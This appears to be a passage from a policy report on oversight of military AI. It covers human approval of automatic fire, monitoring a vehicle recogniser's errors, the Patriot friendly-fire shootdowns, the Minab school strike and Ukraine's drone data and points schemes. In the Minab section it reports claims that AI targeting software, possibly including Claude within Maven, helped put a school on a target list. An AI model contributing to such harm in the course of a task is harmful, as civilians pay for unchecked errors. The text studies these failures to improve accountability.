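Human approval takes time, and the delay can endanger the people a weapon is meant to protect. Suppose radar detects a rocket three kilometres from a field hospital, ten seconds from impact at 300 metres per second. If an operator takes eight seconds to confirm the target, the interceptor may launch too late. On this view, insisting on approval puts a principle ahead of the patients' safety. In 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was asked whether a human would always be in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli quotes him as answering, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

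Machines may also be better at some of the work. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that, in a later trial in the same series, the best software produced battle plans in under a minute and 97% were workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario, which may have put the humans at a disadvantage. The trial also tested planning, where someone can still read the plan before anyone acts on it.

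The history of air defence only partly supports the argument for speed. In two accidents in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an error in an automated aid set off a cascade of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

The case for firing without approval is therefore strongest when the target is a rocket, the defended area is small, and no aircraft are supposed to be there. The hospital's commander could allow automatic fire in one sector of the sky, keep friendly pilots out of it, and require human approval again whenever an aircraft has to cross. The same reasoning doesn't apply at the base gate, where almost every driver is innocent and a concrete barrier could give the guard more time.

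## Monitoring, incident reports and investigations

Even a carefully configured system can develop unforeseen faults. Suppose the harvest begins, farm lorries fill the road to the base, and the vehicle recogniser's error rate on civilian vehicles rises from 1% to 5%. If 400 civilian vehicles pass each day, the software now wrongly marks 20 of them as hostile instead of 4. The extra 16 errors a day add up to 480 if the fault lasts 30 days, but 48 if it lasts 3 days.

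News of the fault has to pass through several hands before it leads to a lasting repair, and it can get stuck with any of them:

| Step | Who acts at the gate | What commonly stops the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The software stores its marks, and a guard notes what each vehicle really was | Nobody writes down the truth, or the computer deletes old pictures |
| Notice | An officer compares the records with the 1% limit | Each guard sees only a few errors per shift |
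| Report | The guard or officer tells the office that manages the recogniser | Fear of blame, a long form, or no known address |
| Investigate | Engineers, testers and an experienced guard look for the cause | The engineers cannot get the pictures, or the inquiry ends with "guard error" |
| Decide | The commander decides about the gate, and the owner of the requirement about the software | Nobody has both the authority and the money |
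| Repair | The contractor retrains the model, or trainers change the drill | The fix waits for the next scheduled update |
| Confirm | Testers and guards check the repair on new vehicles | Everyone assumes that it worked |

Once an officer notices the problem, the commander can tell guards to ignore the software's marks on lorries and check every lorry themselves, so the bad marks can stop affecting drivers before the software is repaired. The army should therefore measure both how long guards rely on bad marks and how long the software stays broken. The first period can be much shorter than the second, but the base is also less likely to spot a lorry bomb while it has no working software for lorries.

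A toolkit from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, says teams should monitor much more than error rates once a system is in service. They should watch for changes in the surroundings, new data that degrade the system, misuse, unplanned uses, and users losing their skills. At the gate, for example, a guard could lose the ability to judge a vehicle when the screen is off. The toolkit also calls for a way to switch off or roll back a system that isn't working as intended, regular updates to the written statements of concern, and conditions that trigger the system's automatic retirement.

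CDAO also wants teams to enter near misses in a shared incident repository so that other projects can learn from them. For example, a guard may aim at a lorry driver and recognise him before firing. Nobody has to investigate because there was no injury, but engineers could learn as much about the software from this event as from a shooting. The toolkit's monitoring items do not assign tasks to specific people or set deadlines, so a programme manager would have to add both.

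The written records that Dorsey and colleagues recommend would also speed up the investigation. For the lorries, an engineer would want the known limits of the training pictures, the model version, that week's threshold, and a record of which marks the guards had checked. These might let the engineer find the cause in an afternoon, when it would otherwise be hard to tell whether the model, the camera or the traffic had changed. Dorsey and colleagues also want developers to take part in incident analysis, which a contract would have to provide for in advance.

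### Detecting the rise from 1% to 5%

Suppose staff pick 20 civilian vehicles at random each day, establish what they were, and look up how the software marked them. That makes 140 vehicles a week. The staff raise an alarm if they find five or more errors in a week. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives the approximate chance of an alarm when the average number of errors is λ:

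P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

At an error rate of 5%, λ is 140 × 0.05 = 7, and the alarm sounds in about 83% of weeks. At the normal rate of 1%, λ is 1.4, and the alarm sounds about once every 70 weeks.

The commander's rule of switching off the software after ten false marks in a day would work faster. It would almost always catch a jump to 20 on the first day, if the guards recognised the marks as false. But guards who trust the screen may log 20 suspicious lorries, and an officer reading the log may conclude that the enemy has become more active. The random check protects against this because staff establish what each vehicle was without relying on the mark.

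At a 5% error rate, the check finds about one error a day, so the fifth error arrives after five days on average, too late to correct the fault within three days. Staff would need to check 47 vehicles a day to have the same 83% chance of an alarm within three days. Smaller faults are harder to catch. If the error rate only doubled to 2%, the original check would raise an alarm in about 15% of weeks, and the fault would typically go undetected for more than six weeks.

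The same check can help confirm a repair, but one week without an alarm is weak evidence. If the repair had done nothing, there would still be no alarm in 17% of weeks, though two such weeks in a row would occur only about 3% of the time.

These figures assume that the staff know what the vehicles were. If clerks match some marks with the wrong lorry, making another 2% of vehicles look like errors, the alarm will sound in about four out of ten normal weeks, and officers will soon ignore it.

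Someone at a gate can walk up to a lorry and look inside, but such a reliable check is rarely possible in combat. After an air strike, the evidence may lie under rubble in enemy territory, and witnesses may be dead or afraid to talk. Armies also tend to look harder at what they hit than at what they passed over, so they seldom learn about the targets their software missed. Analysts can watch for indirect signs, such as a shift in the software's confidence scores or growing disagreement between sensors. These show that something has changed, but analysts still need to investigate individual cases thoroughly to find out whether the software is wrong.

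### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq: a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18. The Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot died.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. As the Tornado descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

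The board of inquiry found many contributing factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter, based on the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Planners had routed aircraft without enough regard for where the Patriots were. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

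People in the US military already knew about some of these weaknesses. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, reported that the IFF system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study from the US Army's research laboratory, adds that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot's software misclassifying objects it tracked. Engineers did not fully correct this in later upgrades, and trainers did not teach crews about it. The crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

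So testers had recorded and reported the fault years before the war. Their reports reached the people who had to decide on a repair, but not the soldiers who had to use the faulty software.

There are two reasons not to judge those people too harshly. First, the fault in the F/A-18 case would have been hard to foresee. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, notes that several Patriot radars close together produced a false missile track when they followed the same aircraft. Second, the fault was rare relative to the traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could kill someone. Meanwhile, the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly succeeded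 each time. An official weighing a rare misclassification against incoming missiles may have thought the repair could wait.

An earlier failure of the same weapon showed the danger of delaying a software fix. *Machine Failing* recounts that in 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

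According to Hawley, the Army produced new software after 2003 and tested it with soldiers in 2006. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common in the trial. Evaluators came under heavy pressure to pass the system anyway, on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later.

One cause was a gap in the Army's rules. If equipment fails a test, the programme manager has to submit a plan for fixing it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. But many of the Patriot's problems concerned training, and the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible for training. Managers could therefore label a problem "a training issue" and treat it as closed. Hawley took part in the trial and wanted the Army to take human performance more seriously, so the account isn't neutral. But it is equally critical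 of Hawley's own colleagues, who had assessed the Patriot for 20 years without warning about its two biggest human problems, crews' weakening control over the automation and their need for more expertise.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The London research group Airwars puts the toll at 157 to 168 and has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once belonged to the base, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)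 found that satellite pictures showed separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

Senior US officials have also confirmed that the military used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to identify high-priority targets in the campaign, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That does not establish whether or how the military used Maven for this particular building.

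The rest comes from press reports that rely largely on unnamed officials. An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who prepared targets never learned of it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that US records listed the site as a naval facility, that the analyst flagged the change in 2019, and that the systems involved did not exchange data. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the department's list of protected sites was also well known to be out of date.

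News reports disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* made the same case more firmly. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review and reported that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

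Some commentary claims more than this evidence supports. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI, although Bloomberg reported several causes. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, used within Maven, had identified the school. They cite a newsletter post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was unfairly blamed.

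Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could be true in a narrow sense even if Bloomberg is right. *Machine Failing* describes a common definition under which software fails only when its code does not meet its performance requirements. A program that accurately passed on an old database entry would not have failed by that definition, even if it helped put a school on a target list. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported that month. If so, one of the suppliers lacked the information it would need to look for a fault.

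The conflicting reports may describe parts of a single sequence in which somebody recorded the building as military, nobody acted on the analyst's correction, software may have moved the old entry to the top of a list, and people approved it without looking at newer pictures. Only the target records and software logs could show whether this happened.

The Pentagon has these records but has not published its findings. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and the department then opened a formal investigation, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). CNN reports that investigators from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted their findings to the command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In May the head of Central Command said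 the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that advisers to the defence secretary had told staff to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

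President Trump said in the summer that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible for the strike. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission has reported that the strike killed 157 people and that there are grounds to believe it was a war crime.

Nine months is not unusually long for a full inquiry. The British summary on the Tornado came out 14 months after the shootdown. But the Pentagon can move faster. The Associated Press points out that the department accepted responsibility and explained its operations less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

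If the reports about the 2019 note are right, the only correction needed was to change one database entry from "naval facility" to "school". Checking the software's error rate on test pictures would not have revealed the problem, because the record was out of date. The analyst needed a way to send a correction to everyone who used the entry, and the target list needed a rule that flagged any site whose pictures nobody had reviewed recently. Such a warning also has to arrive sooner than an investigation's findings. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry, so the campaign was ending or already over when the findings reached Central Command.

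### Aviation's example

Dorsey and colleagues name aviation as a field where incident reporting and feedback are standard. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics since 1976. It removes their names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. People have some reason to trust NASA with their mistakes, since it neither licenses nor disciplines them. Civil accident investigators also work separately from prosecutors and aim to prevent future accidents.

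Military aviation has adopted parts of this. After a full inquiry into a serious accident, the UK Ministry of Defence used to give Parliament a summary for non-specialists, as its *Military aircraft accident summary* explains. The Tornado board also exchanged evidence openly with American investigators. It recommended that they receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on how the Americans acted on their own report. Because the summary was public, other forces could learn from it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, uses the case to teach air defenders that an automatic system works within the parameters people give it.

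Without official reports, outsiders have to rely on news coverage. The public AI Incident Database has an entry on the Patriot shootdowns based on press articles. A collection like this is unlikely to include many military near misses, because reporters seldom hear of them.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Air accident investigators can usually reach the wreckage and read the flight recorders, and no enemy studies their reports for weaknesses to exploit. Airlines also lose customers if people think flying is dangerous. A defence ministry is under less pressure to look for its own mistakes, because the civilians endangered by a military system are often foreigners who cannot vote against the government.

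### Secrecy, blame and outside investigators

The case for secrecy is strongest for technical detail. If the army announced that its recogniser misses bread vans in the rain, a bomber could use a bread van on a rainy day. But the army can hide a fault from the enemy and still tell its own guards, and the worst failures in both cases were internal. Patriot crews did not know what the testers knew, and in the Minab reports, the analyst and the people who prepared targets worked for the same government.

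An army can release different amounts of detail about an incident to different readers. Every unit that uses the same model should get a warning within days, even if the cause is still unknown. The US Army's lessons centre did something similar in 2003, when it wrote a briefing on the Patriot incidents to spread lessons quickly, without stating their causes, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Engineers and testers with security clearance need the full technical record. Parliament and the public can have a plain account of what happened, who was harmed and what will change, without the details that would help an attacker.

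Speed matters more when many units share the same software. Small Wars Journal argues that the 2003 failure was confined to a single battery, while an AI fault today would be copied to every unit running the model. This overstates the contrast, because the broad classification criteria were part of the Patriot's programming and not specific to one battery. The Patriot case therefore also supports the need for speed when software is shared.

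Fear of blame stops reports earlier and less visibly. A guard who reports that the software is wrong about lorries may have to admit accepting its marks for a week. Official inquiries often give people good reason to worry. *Machine Failing* found that the 153-page official report on the 1988 Vincennes shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody responsible for its confusing touch-screen controls was held accountable.

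The McCain case also shows that crews may know a great deal that no one has asked them about. Sailors regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid changing the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, though it could have done so years earlier, and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Under protected reporting, anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake or a near miss, including the guard at the gate, would not be disciplined for it. An office outside the chain of command would receive the report and remove the name. To avoid sheltering people who break the law of war, an army could exclude deliberate or reckless attacks, much as aviation excludes accidents and crimes, and let criminal investigators gather their own evidence. But in war people often disagree about whether an attack was a mistake or reckless, and a soldier who is unsure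 will probably stay silent. The protection is therefore likely to work best for small faults and near misses, such as misread lorries, and reports of these could prevent a later killing.

Serious incidents need investigators who are independent of the responsible command. These investigators would need security clearance, access to logs and old model versions, and the power to question contractors as well as soldiers. The McCain case is a precedent, because a civilian agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigated the collision and concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. But the collision was a peacetime accident with a merchant ship, so the Navy had fewer secrets to protect than it would after an air strike.

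The Minab case suggests that independence during the investigation is not enough. The investigators came from outside Central Command but handed their findings to it, and the Pentagon decided when to publish. Members of Congress have had little success in forcing publication. In June, senators tried to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the department submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July.

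A law could, for example, require an unclassified summary within 90 days and let someone outside the responsible command decide what to redact. A fixed deadline might produce a shallow report when the causes go back years, as they reportedly do in this case. The first summary could include that caveat and still identify the kind of record that every unit should stop trusting.

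## Updating systems from field data: Ukraine and Maven

Suppose investigators trace the vehicle recogniser's errors to a shortage of farm lorries in its training pictures. The base can soon supply more pictures, but turning them into better software takes six steps:

1. Collection. The base stores the pictures, with the software's marks and the model version.
2. Labelling. People record what each picture shows.
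3. Retraining. Engineers adjust the model until its answers agree better with the labels.
4. Checking. Testers try the new version on pictures that the engineers did not use.
5. Release. The army installs the new version and keeps the old one in case it has to go back.
6. Renewed use. Guards rely on the new marks, and the cameras start collecting pictures for the next version.

Mistakes in collecting and labelling data are the hardest to catch later, because engineers and testers often use the same pictures. If a clerk labels every lorry that guards stopped as "hostile", the new model will learn to mark lorries as hostile. It will then pass a test whose labels contain the same mistake.

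### What the field record leaves out

*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that a large share of drone missions fail, mostly because of problems with the radio link between drone and pilot. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot also loses the video, so failed missions often leave no footage. The surviving footage may therefore come mainly from places with little jamming, although pilots most need the software's help where jamming is heavy.

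A model's detections can also determine what data it is later trained on. Elena Davlikanova of CEPA, a think tank, explains that Russian crews fit tanks with cages and improvised armour, so a model trained on older pictures may not recognise them. Suppose 300 tanks appear in a month's video, 100 of them with cages. The software finds 180 of the 200 plain tanks but only 30 of the 100 caged ones, or 210 in all (70%). If engineers retrain it only on the tanks it found, caged tanks will make up 14% of the new pictures, although they are a third of the tanks on the battlefield. The next version will have little chance to learn to recognise the kinds of tanks the last one missed. To prevent this, people have to search a random sample of the video themselves, including stretches where the software found nothing.

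### Ukraine's marketplace and data platforms

Under Ukraine's older, centralised procurement system, manufacturers almost never received feedback on how their equipment performed, according to CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital*. The government has since built several faster channels for this feedback, many of them through Brave1, a state-backed body for developing defence technology.

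Brave1 Market is an online shop for front-line units. A unit orders a drone or a jammer from the manufacturer, the state pays, and the unit can leave a review. *What do front-line units pick most* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the shop offered 1,800 items and units had ordered more than $2 billion worth. Items in stock arrived in about eight days. Not everything on sale uses AI, but the government wants to put AI on every front-line drone.

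The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* adds that data from the shop and from battlefield software help define requirements for central purchases. Soldiers' experience can therefore change what the state buys for everyone. Orders alone would be a poor guide, since a unit may pick a mediocre drone when it is the only one in stock.

Developers have three further ways to learn from the front:

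- Test in Ukraine, which Brave1 launched in 2025, lets foreign companies try drones, robots, AI and electronic warfare equipment in conditions close to combat. Front-line users tell them directly what worked.
- Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026 and runs on software from the American company Palantir. Ukrainian developers who pass a security check can train and test models there, at first mainly for detecting and intercepting attack drones. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.
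- Avengers Labs, which the ministry opened to Ukrainian companies in August 2026, holds 5 million labelled video frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets. Most come from DELTA, the military's system for sharing battlefield information. Partner countries can join, and Britain signed an agreement for access the same month, according to UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*.

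Companies can train models on the Avengers data but cannot remove the data. An official explains in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that companies send their training and validation code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. This arrangement protects military secrets and gives Ukraine bargaining power. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that a partner that leaves also loses the new footage needed to keep a model current.

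The restriction may make quality control harder. An engineer who could browse the frames might notice a burnt-out tank labelled as a working one. If outside developers see only scores, the ministry has to find such mistakes itself. It has people who know the subject, since operators with combat experience label the footage. But it would also need to withhold some frames from all developers for independent tests.

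Detection software trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Calculating that percentage requires a count of the targets the software missed, but the announcement does not explain how they were counted. It also gives no false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how often the software marks a civilian car as a military vehicle.

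### Points for confirmed hits

Units exchange points earned in combat for much of what they order. The scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024. To earn points, a crew typically needs video from the attacking drone and from a second drone that shows the result (Shevko, 2025, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*). Analysts in Kyiv check the footage and award the points. In mid-2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded.

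The ministry steers the scheme by changing the values. The BBC and Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, report these changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| By July 2025 | Killing a soldier earns 6 points instead of 2, as Russia sends small groups on foot or motorbikes |
| September 2025 | Points for hitting soldiers double |
| March 2026 | Units earn extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems |
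| April 2026 | Killing a drone operator earns twice as much as killing an infantryman |
| December 2026 | Shooting down a jet-powered attack drone earns five times as much as a propeller-driven one |

This is a balancing loop with an unusually short delay. If crews neglect a target that the general staff considers important, officials can raise its value within weeks or months, and the crews that respond receive more equipment. Dmytro Zhluktenko, who analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the scheme was "absolutely" getting soldiers to pursue different targets, which he considered its purpose (interview reposted by Low, 2026).

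The loop corrects for too few confirmed hits on the targets Kyiv values most, but it has no comparable way to correct for strikes that harm civilians, because no published part of the scheme deducts points for them. It also provides little information about why attacks fail, since crews have no reason to submit videos of misses.

### How the reward has affected behaviour

People rewarded for one measurable result may pursue it even when it doesn't serve the intended purpose. Under the early values, destroying a tank earned 40 points, as many as killing 20 soldiers. A crew with one drone left might see a tank in the distance and three soldiers moving towards a neighbouring trench. The crew would earn 40 points for the tank and 6 for the soldiers, even if the soldiers were the greater danger.

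Shevko reports that something like this did happen, with some drone teams chasing armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close. After heated monthly meetings between the commander-in-chief and leading drone commanders, officials raised the value of infantry targets. The scheme had distorted the teams' priorities, but commanders noticed and had the authority to correct it.

Other side effects are harder to fix by changing a number. According to Shevko, some units withheld intelligence from neighbouring units or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, where there were more targets. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and attacked vehicles that were already disabled.

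The best-documented case concerns false records. In December 2024 one brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most successful drone units, which made its neighbours suspicious. Yurii Butusov investigated and described the results in *Destruction rating*. The brigade had fought very well, but its records counted some deaths several times. They also listed two assault groups as killed when the video showed otherwise, and an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. Officials deducted 300 points, tightened their checks and let neighbouring units examine one another's reports. Such errors could also mislead engineers if they used the records to learn which drones work best.

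Butusov's findings are separate from a later video alleging that Ukrainian soldiers buy fake strike footage. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* traces that story to Russian channels and finds no evidence for it.

The scheme also contains a reinforcing loop. Units with many drones make more hits, earn more points and get still more drones, while a new unit may lack the drones to start earning points. One pilot compared it to football's Premier League. The effect is limited because in many units the scheme supplied only about a fifth of the drones in 2025, and the rest came from ordinary state deliveries and donations.

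A larger dispute is over whether points drew drones away from supply lines. Early in 2026 Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a Ukrainian company, argued that ePoints had given units false incentives to kill infantry at the front instead of hitting vehicles and communications 10 to 40 kilometres behind it. Gusiev reports the replies in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, confirmed that they hit targets at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres, and that infantry made up 39% of their targets against a planned 30%. But he blamed a shortage of crews and army corps commanders, who all ask for help against infantry. Another officer pointed to Russian jamming, which stops many drones from reaching the rear.

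So the pattern O'Leary described is real, but the points may not have caused it. The ministry could investigate, since it knows when each value changed and has records of hits before and after. It would have to account for changes in Russian tactics, which are usually why it changes the values. The December increase in points for jet drones is a fairly good test. If the points work as intended, interceptions should rise faster than the number of jet drones Russia launches, and officials could check whether crews shot down fewer ordinary attack drones as a result.

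Defenders of the scheme blame selfish commanders for its worst effects. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko told Shevko that such commanders were a minority, and recalled two who each insisted that the other take the credit for a disputed hit. He may be right that most units cooperate, but somebody still needs to check that commanders ignore the incentive when they should, because the scheme works well only if they do.

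### Lawfulness and the wartime exemption

Ukraine decided early on not to apply its planned AI rules to the armed forces. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation and now defence minister, said so when presenting a White Paper on AI regulation in June 2024, according to Mezha's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation presented the White Paper* (2024). The International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* explains that the government believes restricting defence AI would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against the state that attacked it. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. International humanitarian law still applies, including the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

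The government has a good case against rules that would delay urgent updates. If Russia changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone held for six months for certification may be useless when it arrives. The government's case against recording civilian harm or publishing an outline of how legal review works is weaker, because neither would have to delay a drone.

Little about that review is public. Brave1 offers developers legal guidance, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*. The ministry's summary of the entry criteria for Avengers Labs covers ties to Russia, sanctions and work in occupied territory, and refers to a cabinet resolution for the other criteria. Goussac and Boulanin, who studied Ukraine, the United States and Britain, found it difficult to establish how such states carry out their commitments to responsible AI when they speed up procurement.

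Yurii Myronenko, the defence ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that AI may recommend an attack but that the operator ultimately decides. This fits one common use that the ministry describes for models trained on Avengers data, in which an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last stretch. It fits less easily with another, in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". In its description, the ministry does not specify whether that logic requires an operator's approval before every strike.

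The points scheme could help with legal oversight because it produces video of so many attacks. Two US military lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in *Ready Soldier One* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that the footage lets investigators examine a strike afterwards and may deter crimes. But they could not establish whether units must submit all their footage, so a crew might withhold video of a questionable strike. They also note that the hope of points might encourage attacks based on incomplete intelligence. They expect the shortage of drones to discourage careless strikes, though a crew that earns new drones by hitting targets has less reason to conserve them.

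A legal check of drone video would have to look for signs of surrender. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026) describes a video in which a Russian soldier notices a drone almost upon him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The drone's video cuts out, and a second drone films his body. The law protects a soldier who clearly surrenders, but not one who tries to escape, and his reaction in those few seconds may not show which he was doing. An analyst who has to confirm a kill can do so without considering whether the soldier was surrendering.

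The scheme does give crews one incentive for restraint. An analyst told the BBC that capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. Crews therefore have a reason to let a soldier surrender if somebody can reach him to take him prisoner.

Legal review of a small sample of drone strikes looks feasible. The President of Ukraine said in January 2026 that drones had hit 819,737 targets in the past year, or about 2,250 a day. Lawyers who reviewed a random 1% would have 22 or 23 cases a day. They should draw the sample from all drone flights, including those for which nobody claimed points, so that crews could not hide a bad strike by not submitting it. DELTA already receives much of the video. To assess civilian harm, the lawyers would also need reports from people on the ground, since a drone's camera may not show who was inside a building.

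### Maven and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

The US military relied more on conversation than on combat footage to develop its Maven Smart System. Maven gathers images and other sensor data, highlights possible targets and passes a proposed strike through the chain of command. From 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) studied this process for *Building the Tech Coalition* by interviewing participants and attending one of the exercises.

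The corps worked in 90-day cycles. Its leaders set goals instead of fixed requirements, and companies wrote or changed software, sometimes with two competing on the same task. Soldiers then tried the software in an exercise that started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. A separate contractor tested the software continuously.

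The cycle led to specific repairs. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it in different conditions. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. At Scarlet Dragon, an engineer nearby could ask them why, whereas Ukraine's points scheme would hold little record of such a decision unless the crew wrote a review.

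Exercises also make it easier to count errors, because the organisers know where they put the practice targets and can tell which ones the software missed. But organisers cannot easily reproduce an enemy who changes tactics to defeat the software, which is what Ukraine's footage shows. An army would ideally use both, collecting footage of new disguises at the front and then testing the software against them on a range where the army knows the location of every target.

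The published results mostly concern speed and staffing. Passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

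These figures don't show that the cell chose its targets more accurately. Probasco withheld details of the system because it is in use, and relied on unattributed interviews with people, most of whom had helped build it. The comparison is also between an exercise and a real war fought with older technology, so it cannot isolate the software's contribution. The corps's commander judged progress by targeting efficiency. This left developers free to change direction but, like the points in Ukraine, rewarded what was easiest to count.

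The exercises continue three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War, so the corps could use them to measure targeting errors as well as speed. Organisers could park an ambulance and a school bus among the practice targets and count how often the cell selects them. They could also plant an outdated entry in the target database, like the one reported after the Minab strike, and see whether anyone notices it before the order to fire.

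## Who runs the loops: offices, powers and staff

Error logs, exercises and drone videos improve nothing unless some office acts on them. Suppose forty bases now use the vehicle recogniser, and the army sets up an office to look after all of them. A guard at one gate reports that the software marks farm lorries as hostile. The office needs six things to turn that report into a repair at every gate:

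| What the office needs | At the gates | What may happen without it |
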